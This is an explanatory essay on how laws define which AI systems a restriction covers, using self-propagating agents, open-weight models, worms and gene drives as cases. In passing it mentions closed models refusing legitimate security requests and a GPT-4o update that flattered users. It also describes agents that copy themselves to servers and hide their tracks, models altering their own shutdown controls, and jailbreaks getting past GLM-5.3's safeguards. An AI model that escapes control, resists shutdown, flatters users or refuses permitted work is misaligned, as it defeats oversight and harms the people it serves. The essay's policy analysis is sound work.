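# Defining which AI systems a restriction covers when they can spread on their own or cannot be recalled

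## The problem of saying which AI systems a restriction covers

A law that restricts artificial intelligence (AI) needs to define which systems it covers, and the drafts that legislators in the United States and Britain put forward in 2026 define them differently. Writing a definition is even harder for AI systems that can spread by making working copies of themselves, and for systems that nobody can take back after release, because a mistake in the definition may be impossible to correct later.

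OpenAI's Astra shows how a change in a ban's wording can affect whether it covers a particular system. OpenAI released the model (the trained program at the core of an AI product) on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly an AI that equals people at most intellectual work. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar is its sponsor in the House. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the word to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman was right, that wording covers Astra. By the time the bill was unveiled on 23 September, the definition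 had narrowed. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it then covered a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that equals people without surpassing them does not meet the first criterion, and probably does not meet the second.

Another clause of the same bill may cover Astra after all. It bans systems with any listed "precursor" trait, and the first trait is a capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article, argues that leading laboratories' current models already have this capacity. It quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors say today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". According to Roll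 Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar had told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that statement does not specify which ones it would stop.

Representative Ro Khanna plans a ban with a different target. According to a CNBC report on a summary of the bill, cited in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the ban would cover models that recursively self-improve (repeatedly build better versions of themselves) or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Astra does none of this when it answers questions in a chat window, but it might when it works on the design of its successor.

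### What a scope definition does in law

A scope definition determines who has duties, which acts are offences and what evidence settles a case. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, each of these can be traced to a defined term. ControlAI is a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced its bill in the British Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

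The central term in ControlAI's draft is "ASI system" (artificial superintelligence system), which means an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The most serious offences depend on that term. A person who develops such a system, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, faces up to life imprisonment, and a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture and destruction of the model and any copy or derivative, unless it needs them as evidence. No court could carry out that order if the model had already reached thousands of strangers' computers.

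The draft's duties apply to a much wider group. It lists "precursor skills", including the ability to break into computer networks and obtain money independently, and ministers would have to prescribe precautions against improving them. Those precautions would bind "persons developing AI systems", and the draft defines an AI system as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A spam filter that learns from its user's mail fits that definition. The draft softens the effect by requiring burdens to be proportionate to the risk, but the filter's developer would still have to find out what its burden is.

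The definitions make recklessness easier to prove. A prosecutor has to show a substantial risk that the accused's activities could lead to an ASI system, which would be very hard to demonstrate directly. So the draft presumes the risk wherever those activities have a material connection with a material improvement in a precursor skill. A prosecutor can then use a test result on hacking, for example, instead of direct proof about superintelligence. An improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would think it meaningful. Thresholds that ministers set count as evidence but are not conclusive.

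Astra could therefore fall outside the definition of an ASI system while the law still covered OpenAI. Under the draft, letting AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research without a person's approval at each material stage is a separate offence with the same penalties. Drafting errors can also change the scope. Section 20 sets a fine for offences under section 13(7), but that subsection is about ministers reviewing their own risk assessment. The offence of ignoring the precautions is in section 13(9), so the fine, read literally, applies to no offence.

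### Models, weights and agents

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. They hold nearly everything the model has learned and are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the file for anyone to download. Fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new examples) or training a second model to imitate it produces a derivative.

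An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. An agent with the right access can rent a server and move files onto it. If it copies its own weights and software there and starts the copy, without a person carrying out the steps, it has replicated itself.

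The abilities that worry legislators often depend on both the model and the software built around it. The same weights can produce only text in one product and operate computers in another. A definition written for models may therefore miss what an agent can do, while a definition written for complete systems allows the developer of the weights to reply that somebody else built the system. Sanders and Casar's summary addresses this by covering any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities, but most of the argument would then be about which modifications count as easy.

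### Why gene drives raised the question early

Regulators had already encountered a technology that spreads after release, the gene drive. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. In the common "homing" design, the element produces a molecular cutter. When an animal inherits the element from only one parent, the cutter breaks the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the break by copying the element into the broken chromosome. The animal then passes the element to nearly all of its young.

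One calculation gives the speed. Let q be the share of all chromosomes of the relevant type that carry the element, and let c be the homing efficiency, the fraction of cases in which the copying works. With random mating, a share q² of animals carry two copies and always pass the element on. A share 2q(1 − q) carry one copy, and they pass it on with probability (1 + c)/2 instead of 1/2. If the element costs its carriers nothing in survival or fertility, its share in the next generation is

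q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + cq(1 − q).

With c = 0.9 and q = 1%, the new share is about 1.9%. An ordinary gene with no effect on fitness would, on average, have stayed at 1%. If the step is repeated, the element is on more than half of all chromosomes after seven generations and on about 99% after ten. Drives spread less readily in real populations, because most reduce fitness somewhat and some chromosomes resist the cutter, but a small release can still become a large one without anyone deciding anything further.

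Regulators have to make decisions earlier for a gene drive built to spread than for a modified crop. An authority can approve one field of the crop, watch it, and refuse the next. With the gene drive, permission may only matter before the first release, and the animals may cross into a country that never approved it. Governments therefore had to decide which organisms to cover while the technology was still in the laboratory, based on predictions of how it would behave. They did much of that work in decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty. An open-weight model poses a similar difficulty, although it needs people to download copies, while a gene drive spreads without human help.

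### What a legal definition has to achieve

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), which he revised after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett listed six general requirements for defining which AI systems a rule covers. The definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing cases that the purpose requires it to cover. It must be precise enough that one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it. People without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to understand and apply it. It should also be practicable, so that officials can decide a case with little effort from information they normally have, and flexible enough to still work as technology advances.

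These requirements differ in legal force. Schuett traces the ban on over-inclusiveness to the European Union's principle of proportionality, and the requirements of precision and understandability to its principle of legal certainty. In the United States, the vagueness doctrine similarly invalidates a statute if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice. Schuett considered only EU and US law and does not think the list is exhaustive.

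Schuett then asked whether existing definitions of "AI" meet the standard and whether definitions built on narrower features do better. The table gives his answers, which he calls subjective.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids over-inclusiveness | No | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids under-inclusiveness | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
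| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The term "AI" is a poor way to define a restriction's scope because it covers systems with very different risks. A definition based on achieving goals covers a game-playing program but misses a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, since that car is not achieving its goal. Schuett concludes that legislators should name the risks they want to reduce and then define the scope by what causes those risks. He groups the causes by how developers build a system, what people use it for and what it can do.

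Schuett argues that "AI" is extremely vague, even though courts cope with vague words in many statutes, and that leaving judges to define it would not make the task easier. He also rejects the Commission's own proposal as a counterexample, calling its definition of AI an "empty shell" because the substance lay in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. ControlAI's draft is a partial counterexample, because its loose definition of an AI system determines who must take precautions, though it does not widen the central offence.

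No column in the table meets the second requirement, so Schuett recommends combining elements. His example is a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added element makes the rule less over-inclusive but also creates another way to avoid it, a drawback the paper gives less attention.

Schuett's confidence that capabilities are precise is less convincing for the systems at issue here. It rests on examples such as the ability to manipulate physical objects, which a machine either has or lacks. An agent might copy itself successfully in only one attempt out of ten, and only onto badly defended computers, and a drafter would have to decide whether that counts as the ability to self-replicate. Schuett also doubts that anyone can define general intelligence well enough for a statute, and suggests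 defining capabilities that could lead to it. His example is recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", but a chess program that trains by playing against itself meets that definition.

Schuett also does not rank over-inclusion and under-inclusion, although the two errors are not equally serious for a technology that spreads. Legislators can narrow an over-inclusive rule, though only after it has blocked useful work and perhaps led to unjust prosecutions. An under-inclusive rule may allow a single release that no amendment can undo.

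Later law has partly followed this advice. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). That label names both a kind of model and a kind of risk. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on "frontier" AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *From Principles to Rules* uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under that definition, a model stops being frontier AI as better models appear, even though copies already in circulation keep the same capabilities.

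The bans remain proposals. The British government will not back Sobel's bill, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Washington in early December, and neither the Sanders and Casar bill nor Khanna's is among them.

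### Three families of definition

Drafters have tried three broad kinds of definition for AI and for gene drives. One, the capability-based definition, covers a system because of what it can do, such as copying itself to another computer without help. Another, the process-based definition, covers a system because of how its developers made it, including inputs such as the amount of computing power used in training.

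These two correspond to Schuett's capabilities and technical approaches. His remaining category, applications, is less useful for a technology that its maker no longer controls, because whoever holds a copy decides how to use it. Drafters have turned instead to effect-based definitions, which cover a system because of the harm it causes or could cause. ControlAI's test of serious damage to national security is mainly effect-based, although it also names the capabilities that must cause the damage.

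## Choosing the property to restrict: spreading without help or being impossible to recall

Each of these definitions must specify a property of a system, and the fear that AI will escape its maker's control involves two. A system is self-propagating if it can copy itself to new hosts and each copy can do the same. It is hard to recall if nobody can reliably find and disable every copy after release, whoever made the copies. An AI system can have either property without the other, but a gene drive built to spread has both, which may be why people tend to discuss them as one.

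### Four systems that separate the properties

| System | Self-propagating | Hard to recall | Latest point at which a restriction works well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | No | No | During use |
| Open-weight model that only people copy | No | Yes | Before release |
| Worm with a working off switch | Yes | No | Before it runs on an open network |
| Agent that spreads and that nobody can trace | Yes | Yes | During building or sealed testing |

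A hosted model runs on its developer's own computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. It can give dangerous answers, but the developer can change it or switch it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Rules on use, with a power to order a suspension, suit this kind of system. They depend on the developer keeping the weights secure, because a stolen copy would be hard to recall.

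OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. The file does nothing until somebody runs it, so the harm comes from what people do with it and from faults that the developer finds too late to correct. Users can switch off any filter outside the model, and with enough fine-tuning they can undo any safeguard inside it. The restriction should therefore apply to release. A ban on building the model would be broader than necessary, because a developer can keep the weights private. A rule on use would require watching everyone with a copy.

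A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files around the world in May 2017, first tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address, which largely stopped that version from spreading. The worm had already disrupted hospitals by then, because a worm spreads without anyone choosing each new victim. Versions without the check soon appeared, so an off switch makes a worm recallable only if it also works on altered copies. A rule against running worms on open networks would suit this case better than a ban on writing them, which would also stop researchers who study them on isolated machines.

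The agent in the last row copies itself to rented or hijacked servers and hides its tracks. A law that restricts release may apply too late, because the agent can escape during a test without anyone publishing it. A restriction has to apply when developers build such an agent or first connect it to the internet. Drafters would still have to decide what counts as a copy of the agent.

### How much spread and how good a recall

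Some simple arithmetic shows how differently the two properties behave. The numbers are illustrations and do not describe any real system.

Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it stops working or someone removes it. One release then leads to R copies in the first round, R² in the second, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

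With R = 0.8, that comes to a total of 5 copies. With R = 1.2, the sum has no limit. The fiftieth round alone would average about 9,100 copies, and growth would continue until the program ran out of computers.

When there are few copies, chance alone can stop an AI system from spreading. Suppose each copy makes 1.2 new copies on average, with the number varying at random according to a Poisson distribution. A line starting from one copy then dies out about 69% of the time. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 2%. A test in which one agent failed to spread would therefore be weak evidence that a large release could not spread.

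For recall, let p be the chance of finding and disabling any given copy, and n the number of copies. If the copies are independent, the chance of removing all of them is pⁿ. With 1,000 copies and p = 99%, that chance is about 0.00004, and an average of ten copies survive. To have a 90% chance of removing all 1,000, the authorities would need about a 99.99% chance of finding and disabling each one. Real copies are not independent. A shared off switch can disable all of them or none, and people who hide a copy on purpose are harder to find than the average user.

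Stopping spread takes far less than finding every copy. If R is 1.2 and defenders disable a fifth of the copies before those make any new ones, R falls to 0.96 and the spread eventually dies out. A self-propagating system can therefore be containable even if nobody could find every copy quickly. But if R stays above 1, a few missed copies can restart the spread, whereas a missed copy of an ordinary open-weight model stays on a disk until a person shares it.

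R also depends on conditions outside the program. It falls when companies patch their computers and rises when cheap servers become easier to rent anonymously. A statute that used "R above 1" as its threshold could therefore cover a system one month and not the next, even if nobody had changed it.

### Gene drives that run out

Gene drive designers distinguish drives by whether their spread ends on its own. The homing drive described earlier is self-sustaining because the element carries everything it needs to copy itself in every generation. A self-limiting drive depends on some part that is not copied.

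The simplest self-limiting design, the split drive, puts the gene for the molecular cutter elsewhere in the genome, separate from the element it copies. The cutter gene passes to the usual half of the young, and the other element passes to more than half only when the parent carries both. If the cutter gene harms survival or fertility enough to reduce its share by 10% per generation, it will be at about 12% of its starting share after twenty generations. By then the other element is rarely copied and is inherited much like an ordinary gene. A daisy-chain drive uses more elements. Element C helps copy B, and B helps copy A, but nothing helps copy C, so C declines first, then B, then A.

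Neither design makes a gene drive easy to recall, because nobody can catch every mosquito that carries it. The drive may still do harm before it fades, but both designs limit that harm without anyone having to find the carriers. A drafter might exempt self-limiting systems for that reason, but the limit can fail. In a daisy-chain drive, a rare genetic rearrangement could let one link copy itself and make the drive self-sustaining. An AI agent programmed to delete itself after 30 days has a weaker limit, since anyone who can edit the program can remove the date. An exemption for self-limiting software would need to depend on how hard the limit is to remove.

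### Words that existing laws and bills use

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act already defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" an AI system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. It defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim. Under a literal reading, a provider that asks every user to delete a model has taken a recall measure even if nobody complies.

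The AI Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal both concern AI systems that reach other businesses and users, and neither mentions models. Recall applies to a system available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The power that matters most for open weights, however, applies to models. *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model "withdraw or recall the model", but the Act does not define what recalling a model means. A provider can switch off a model it hosts. If the weights are open, it can take down its own download page, which is closer to withdrawal, and ask others to do the same.

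*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available to the Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The office can also fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine seems unlikely to make a company retrieve model files from other people's computers, but the threat of one may influence its decision to publish them. The threat is less useful against an agent that escapes from a laboratory, because the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market.

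California's computer crime law, as published in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024), defines a "computer contaminant" as a set of computer instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information in a computer "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information", and gives "self-replicating or self-propagating" viruses and worms as examples. Self-replication is neither necessary nor sufficient under this definition, because spyware that never copies itself can be a contaminant, while a program that copies itself around its owner's network with the owner's permission is not.

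The law makes it an offence to knowingly introduce a contaminant into any computer. A first offence that causes no injury carries a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both. For a worm this works well, but an AI agent could fall outside it in several ways:

- An agent that rents a server and pays for it has the server owner's permission to put files there.
- Its developers may not have designed it to copy itself, since it may have worked out how to do so while pursuing another task.
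- If the agent makes the copy, a prosecutor needs to find a person who introduced it "knowingly".
- The statute exempts acts that are reasonably necessary to an employee's work, which could cover a laboratory's own tests.

Permission is still a useful test for a drafter to borrow. It separates an agent that takes over other people's machines from backup software, which also copies files automatically. It would be a poor test on its own, because an agent with enough money could spread widely with everyone's consent.

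The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, focuses on release. It would forbid anyone to deploy an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly includes open-source release. Participants would have to hand over materials on request, but their systems would not have to pass the tests.

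"Custody" is close to the idea of recall, because a developer can always disable what it still holds. But the wording is ambiguous. If the phrase describes where the system goes, a hosted model is not deployed, because it never leaves the developer's computers. If it describes where the customers are, hosted and open-weight models fall under the same rule. The penalty is also unclear. It is at least $1 million per day of the violation, but the bill does not specify whether the violation in an unlawful open-weight release ends on the day of publication or continues for as long as copies circulate.

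S. 2938 mentions self-replication only as one of the subjects the Department would cover in a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days. The bill's scope depends on computing power alone, so it would not cover a small model that copied itself well. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers to keep control of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which the bill defined to include only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that developers do not control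 copies of released weights on other people's computers, so the shutdown duty did not apply to those copies.

The drafters had little choice, since a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on open weights. But the shutdown duty as written covered the copies that were easiest to stop. The bill dealt with the others by barring developers from making a model or derivative available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. It also counted the "escape" of model weights as a safety incident, and "escape" is one of the few terms in these texts that could cover an agent copying itself out of a laboratory.

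Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). The Hill quotes his objection that a focus on the most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse. This objection concerns the computing threshold and does not settle whether a law should require developers to retain control. A 2025 California bill had a weaker requirement on control. Developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

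### The case for open weights

A law that restricted every AI model that is hard to recall would prohibit open weights altogether, and its opponents have a serious case. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it also values open weights because organisations can adapt a model to their needs, run it where they like and avoid dependence on one supplier. These benefits come largely from the developer's lack of control, which also creates the risk. If the developer could disable every copy, a hospital or government that relied on the model would again depend on the developer.

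Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models (*MIT Technology Review*, cited in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Casper and colleagues, including Seger, add that open weights let outsiders do safety research on models close to the best. Commercial interests complicate the debate on both sides. According to an Axios source cited by Lawfare, leading laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models.

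Defenders against cyberattacks have had practical reasons to want open-weight models, because a developer that can block misuse of its model can also block legitimate use by mistake. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* recounts that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, when closed models failed to help. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then refused security requests from the writer's team.

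The economic objections are to bans specifically. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese open-weight models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It adds that open weights let anyone build a harness, the software that turns a model into a tool for a given task, while the provider of a closed system will build only a few. But when anyone can build a harness, it is harder to predict what a model will be able to do after release.

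### Marginal risk and its baseline

The most influential argument against restricting a particular release is that the release may add little danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. SB 1047 applied a version of this idea by excluding from "critical harm" any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts an open model's net added risk as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get.

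This principle is sound but difficult to apply. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that most current evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm could follow, since users can fine-tune the model later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the further problem that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. In an invented example, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before would together raise it by about 63%, though a regulator might have found each step acceptable.

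The accumulation is worse because open-weight releases cannot be reversed. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next release and stays there even if it proves more dangerous than expected, whereas a developer can remove a closed model from the baseline by withdrawing it.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal in the case of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company judged it so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic researchers tested the model after its release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the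 same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious attackers can do, but noted that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so independent tests are desirable, though the competition does not make the measurements wrong.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 added nothing beyond what the best existing model could do. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, so GLM-5.3 may have added a great deal to what an ordinary criminal could use the week before. The criminal's options are the better baseline for a rule about release, because a release changes who has access.

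The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes that the danger has appeared. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* summarizes an earlier argument by Lambert that downloading weights is not enough to match a model's real performance without the computers and tools to run it. This argument is stronger than the one from the absence of known attacks, because attackers rarely announce their tools and no company sees what people do with a downloaded model. The need for hardware does limit who can misuse a large model, although rented servers and cheaper chips loosen that limit over time.

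Another reply, made in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open one, which gives people time to prepare if the closed models are safe. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of about four months on narrow cyber tasks, where GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed similarly to Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released in February. Four to six months is enough to patch many known flaws if someone acts on the warning, but it does not help anyone recall the open model after its release.

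### What a release rule could do

Critics of bans also doubt that governments could enforce them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* responds that most people would download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and that a US ban can reach those companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more cautious, arguing that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Such rules make copies scarcer but don't recall existing ones, so a person with a saved file and private hardware would be unaffected. Rules for cloud companies might do more against a self-copying agent, because it needs machines to run on and may have to rent them.

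The disagreement over open weights is narrower than a dispute over a ban. *Responsibility follows control* supports an industry letter defending open weights, which it says more than 230 companies and organisations have signed. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting a ban, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. Casper and colleagues suggest giving partial access first, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

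These proposals treat difficulty of recall as a reason to test models before release, and use another property, usually capability, to decide which ones are too dangerous. This choice is more defensible for a drafter, because restricting every model that nobody can recall would be too broad. It would cover a translation model that is harmless in most hands, for example. There is a stronger case for restricting systems solely because they can self-propagate, since their copies can occupy other people's computers and multiply without any further human decision. A self-propagating agent has to be tested before its developer gives it access to an open network.

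## How the Convention on Biological Diversity worded the scope of its decisions

Since 2000, governments have repeatedly had to decide under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) which new technologies to hold back and how to word those decisions. Nearly every country is a party to the Convention, but the United States is not. The parties meet about every two years as the Conference of the Parties (COP) and adopt decisions by consensus. A decision's number begins with the number of the meeting, so XIII/17 comes from the thirteenth and 14/19 from the fourteenth. These decisions are not normally legally binding, although national regulators may follow them. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a separate treaty under the Convention, binds the countries that have joined it.

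| Text | What it covers | Definition | Main verb | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol (2000) | Living modified organisms | In the treaty itself | "Shall" | Many human medicines; for the import procedure, also transit and contained use |
| Decision V/5 (2000) | Products with seed-sterility and related technologies | None | "Recommends" | None |
| Decision X/33 (2010) | Climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Provisional, in a footnote | "Invites" governments to consider guidance | Some carbon capture; small controlled studies |
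| Decision XIII/17 (2016) | Some living modified organisms containing gene drives | For synthetic biology, not for gene drives | "Notes" | None |
| Decision 14/19 (2018) | Organisms containing engineered gene drives | None | "Calls upon" | None for field experiments |

### The Cartagena Protocol's double test

Article 8(g) of the Convention obliges parties to regulate living modified organisms "likely to have adverse environmental impacts", but the Convention does not define "living modified organism". The Cartagena Protocol defines it as any living organism that has a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology.

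To meet this definition, an organism has to pass both a product test and a process test. The product test, "novel combination", depends on what is in the genome. The process test, "modern biotechnology", requires either working on DNA or RNA outside a living organism or fusing cells from different taxonomic families. The technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction and must not be one that traditional breeders use.

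The process test excludes plants that breeders produce by irradiating seeds, however unusual the mutations. It also seems to exclude mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that researchers inject into mosquito eggs to stop the insects from transmitting dengue, because nobody has edited any DNA. The treaty would then not cover their release, even though *Wolbachia* can spread through a wild population. It spreads because uninfected females that mate with infected males have few surviving young. A scientist who uses gene editing to delete a few letters of DNA has used modern biotechnology, but countries disagree about whether the result is a novel combination, as the product test requires.

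Neither half of the definition refers to spreading. The Protocol defines a living organism as any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including sterile organisms and viruses. It therefore covers modified maize that never leaves its field as well as a gene drive mosquito. This scope would be far too wide for a ban, but it is tolerable in the Protocol because the main consequence is that an exporter needs the importing country's agreement, based on a risk assessment, before the first shipment of an organism for release.

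That procedure, the strongest duty in the treaty, applies only to intentional movements across a border. The treaty's definition covers a gene drive mosquito, but the procedure does not apply when the mosquito flies into the next country, which is the movement that matters most. The Protocol requires a government to notify its neighbours if it knows of a release that may spread to them and is likely to do significant harm, but it does not give them a veto. A drafter who correctly defines a self-propagating AI agent could make the same mistake by attaching duties only to "release" or "export".

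The exemption for contained use is better drafted. It covers work inside a facility under specific measures that "effectively limit" the organisms' contact with the outside environment, so the containment has to work. On a literal reading, a laboratory that followed every procedure but let its organisms escape was not engaged in contained use.

### Seed sterility and geoengineering

Decision V/5 concerns genetic use restriction technologies, which critics call "terminator" seeds. In the best-known version, the crop grows normally but its seeds do not germinate, so farmers must buy new seed every year. In another version, the seeds are fertile, but a useful trait stays off until the farmer sprays a particular chemical. The parties worried about both farmers' dependence on seed companies and ecology. The technology they restricted can make a modified crop less likely to spread.

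The decision recommends that parties not approve products with these technologies for field testing until scientific data can justify it. Commercial use has stricter conditions and must wait until transparent, strictly controlled assessments of ecological and socio-economic effects are complete and the conditions for safe use are validated. Splitting the restriction into stages lets research advance without allowing commercial use. The decision sets no end date, so the restriction lasts until the evidence is produced.

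But the parties did not define the technologies in the decision. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers a plant that switches on its resistance to insects after a chemical spray. The recommendation also depends on governments having an approval system, since a country without one has no approval to withhold. No company has brought sterile-seed technology to market, though the decision may have had little to do with that. Monsanto, which was then trying to buy a co-owner of the main patent, had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise the technology.

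Ten years later, in a footnote to decision X/33, the parties did attempt a definition. They counted as geoengineering any technology that deliberately reduces the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, or increases the removal of carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. They excluded equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. The definition holds only "until a more precise definition can be developed".

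Each element of that definition narrows it, but it is still broad. A government that plants forests across a region to absorb carbon is acting deliberately, on a large scale, and in a way that affects biodiversity. Read literally, the footnote covers those forests, although few people would call them geoengineering. The footnote also gives no number for "large scale". In 2012 the parties listed four things that geoengineering may include and again left the definition open.

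One paragraph of the decision asks governments to "ensure" that no such activities take place until there is an adequate scientific basis and appropriate consideration of the risks. But the sentence that introduces the whole list only invites governments to consider the guidance, according to their national circumstances and priorities, so the paragraph can be mistaken for a prohibition when it is quoted without that sentence.

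The Convention's decision on geoengineering exempts small-scale scientific studies if they take place in a controlled setting, serve a need for specific data and follow a thorough assessment of their possible impacts. This makes sense because the effect of spraying particles into the air depends largely on how much a researcher sprays, and the particles eventually fall out. The same exemption would be dangerous for a gene drive built to spread, because the number of animals first released is a poor guide to how far the effects will reach.

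### From synthetic biology to gene drives

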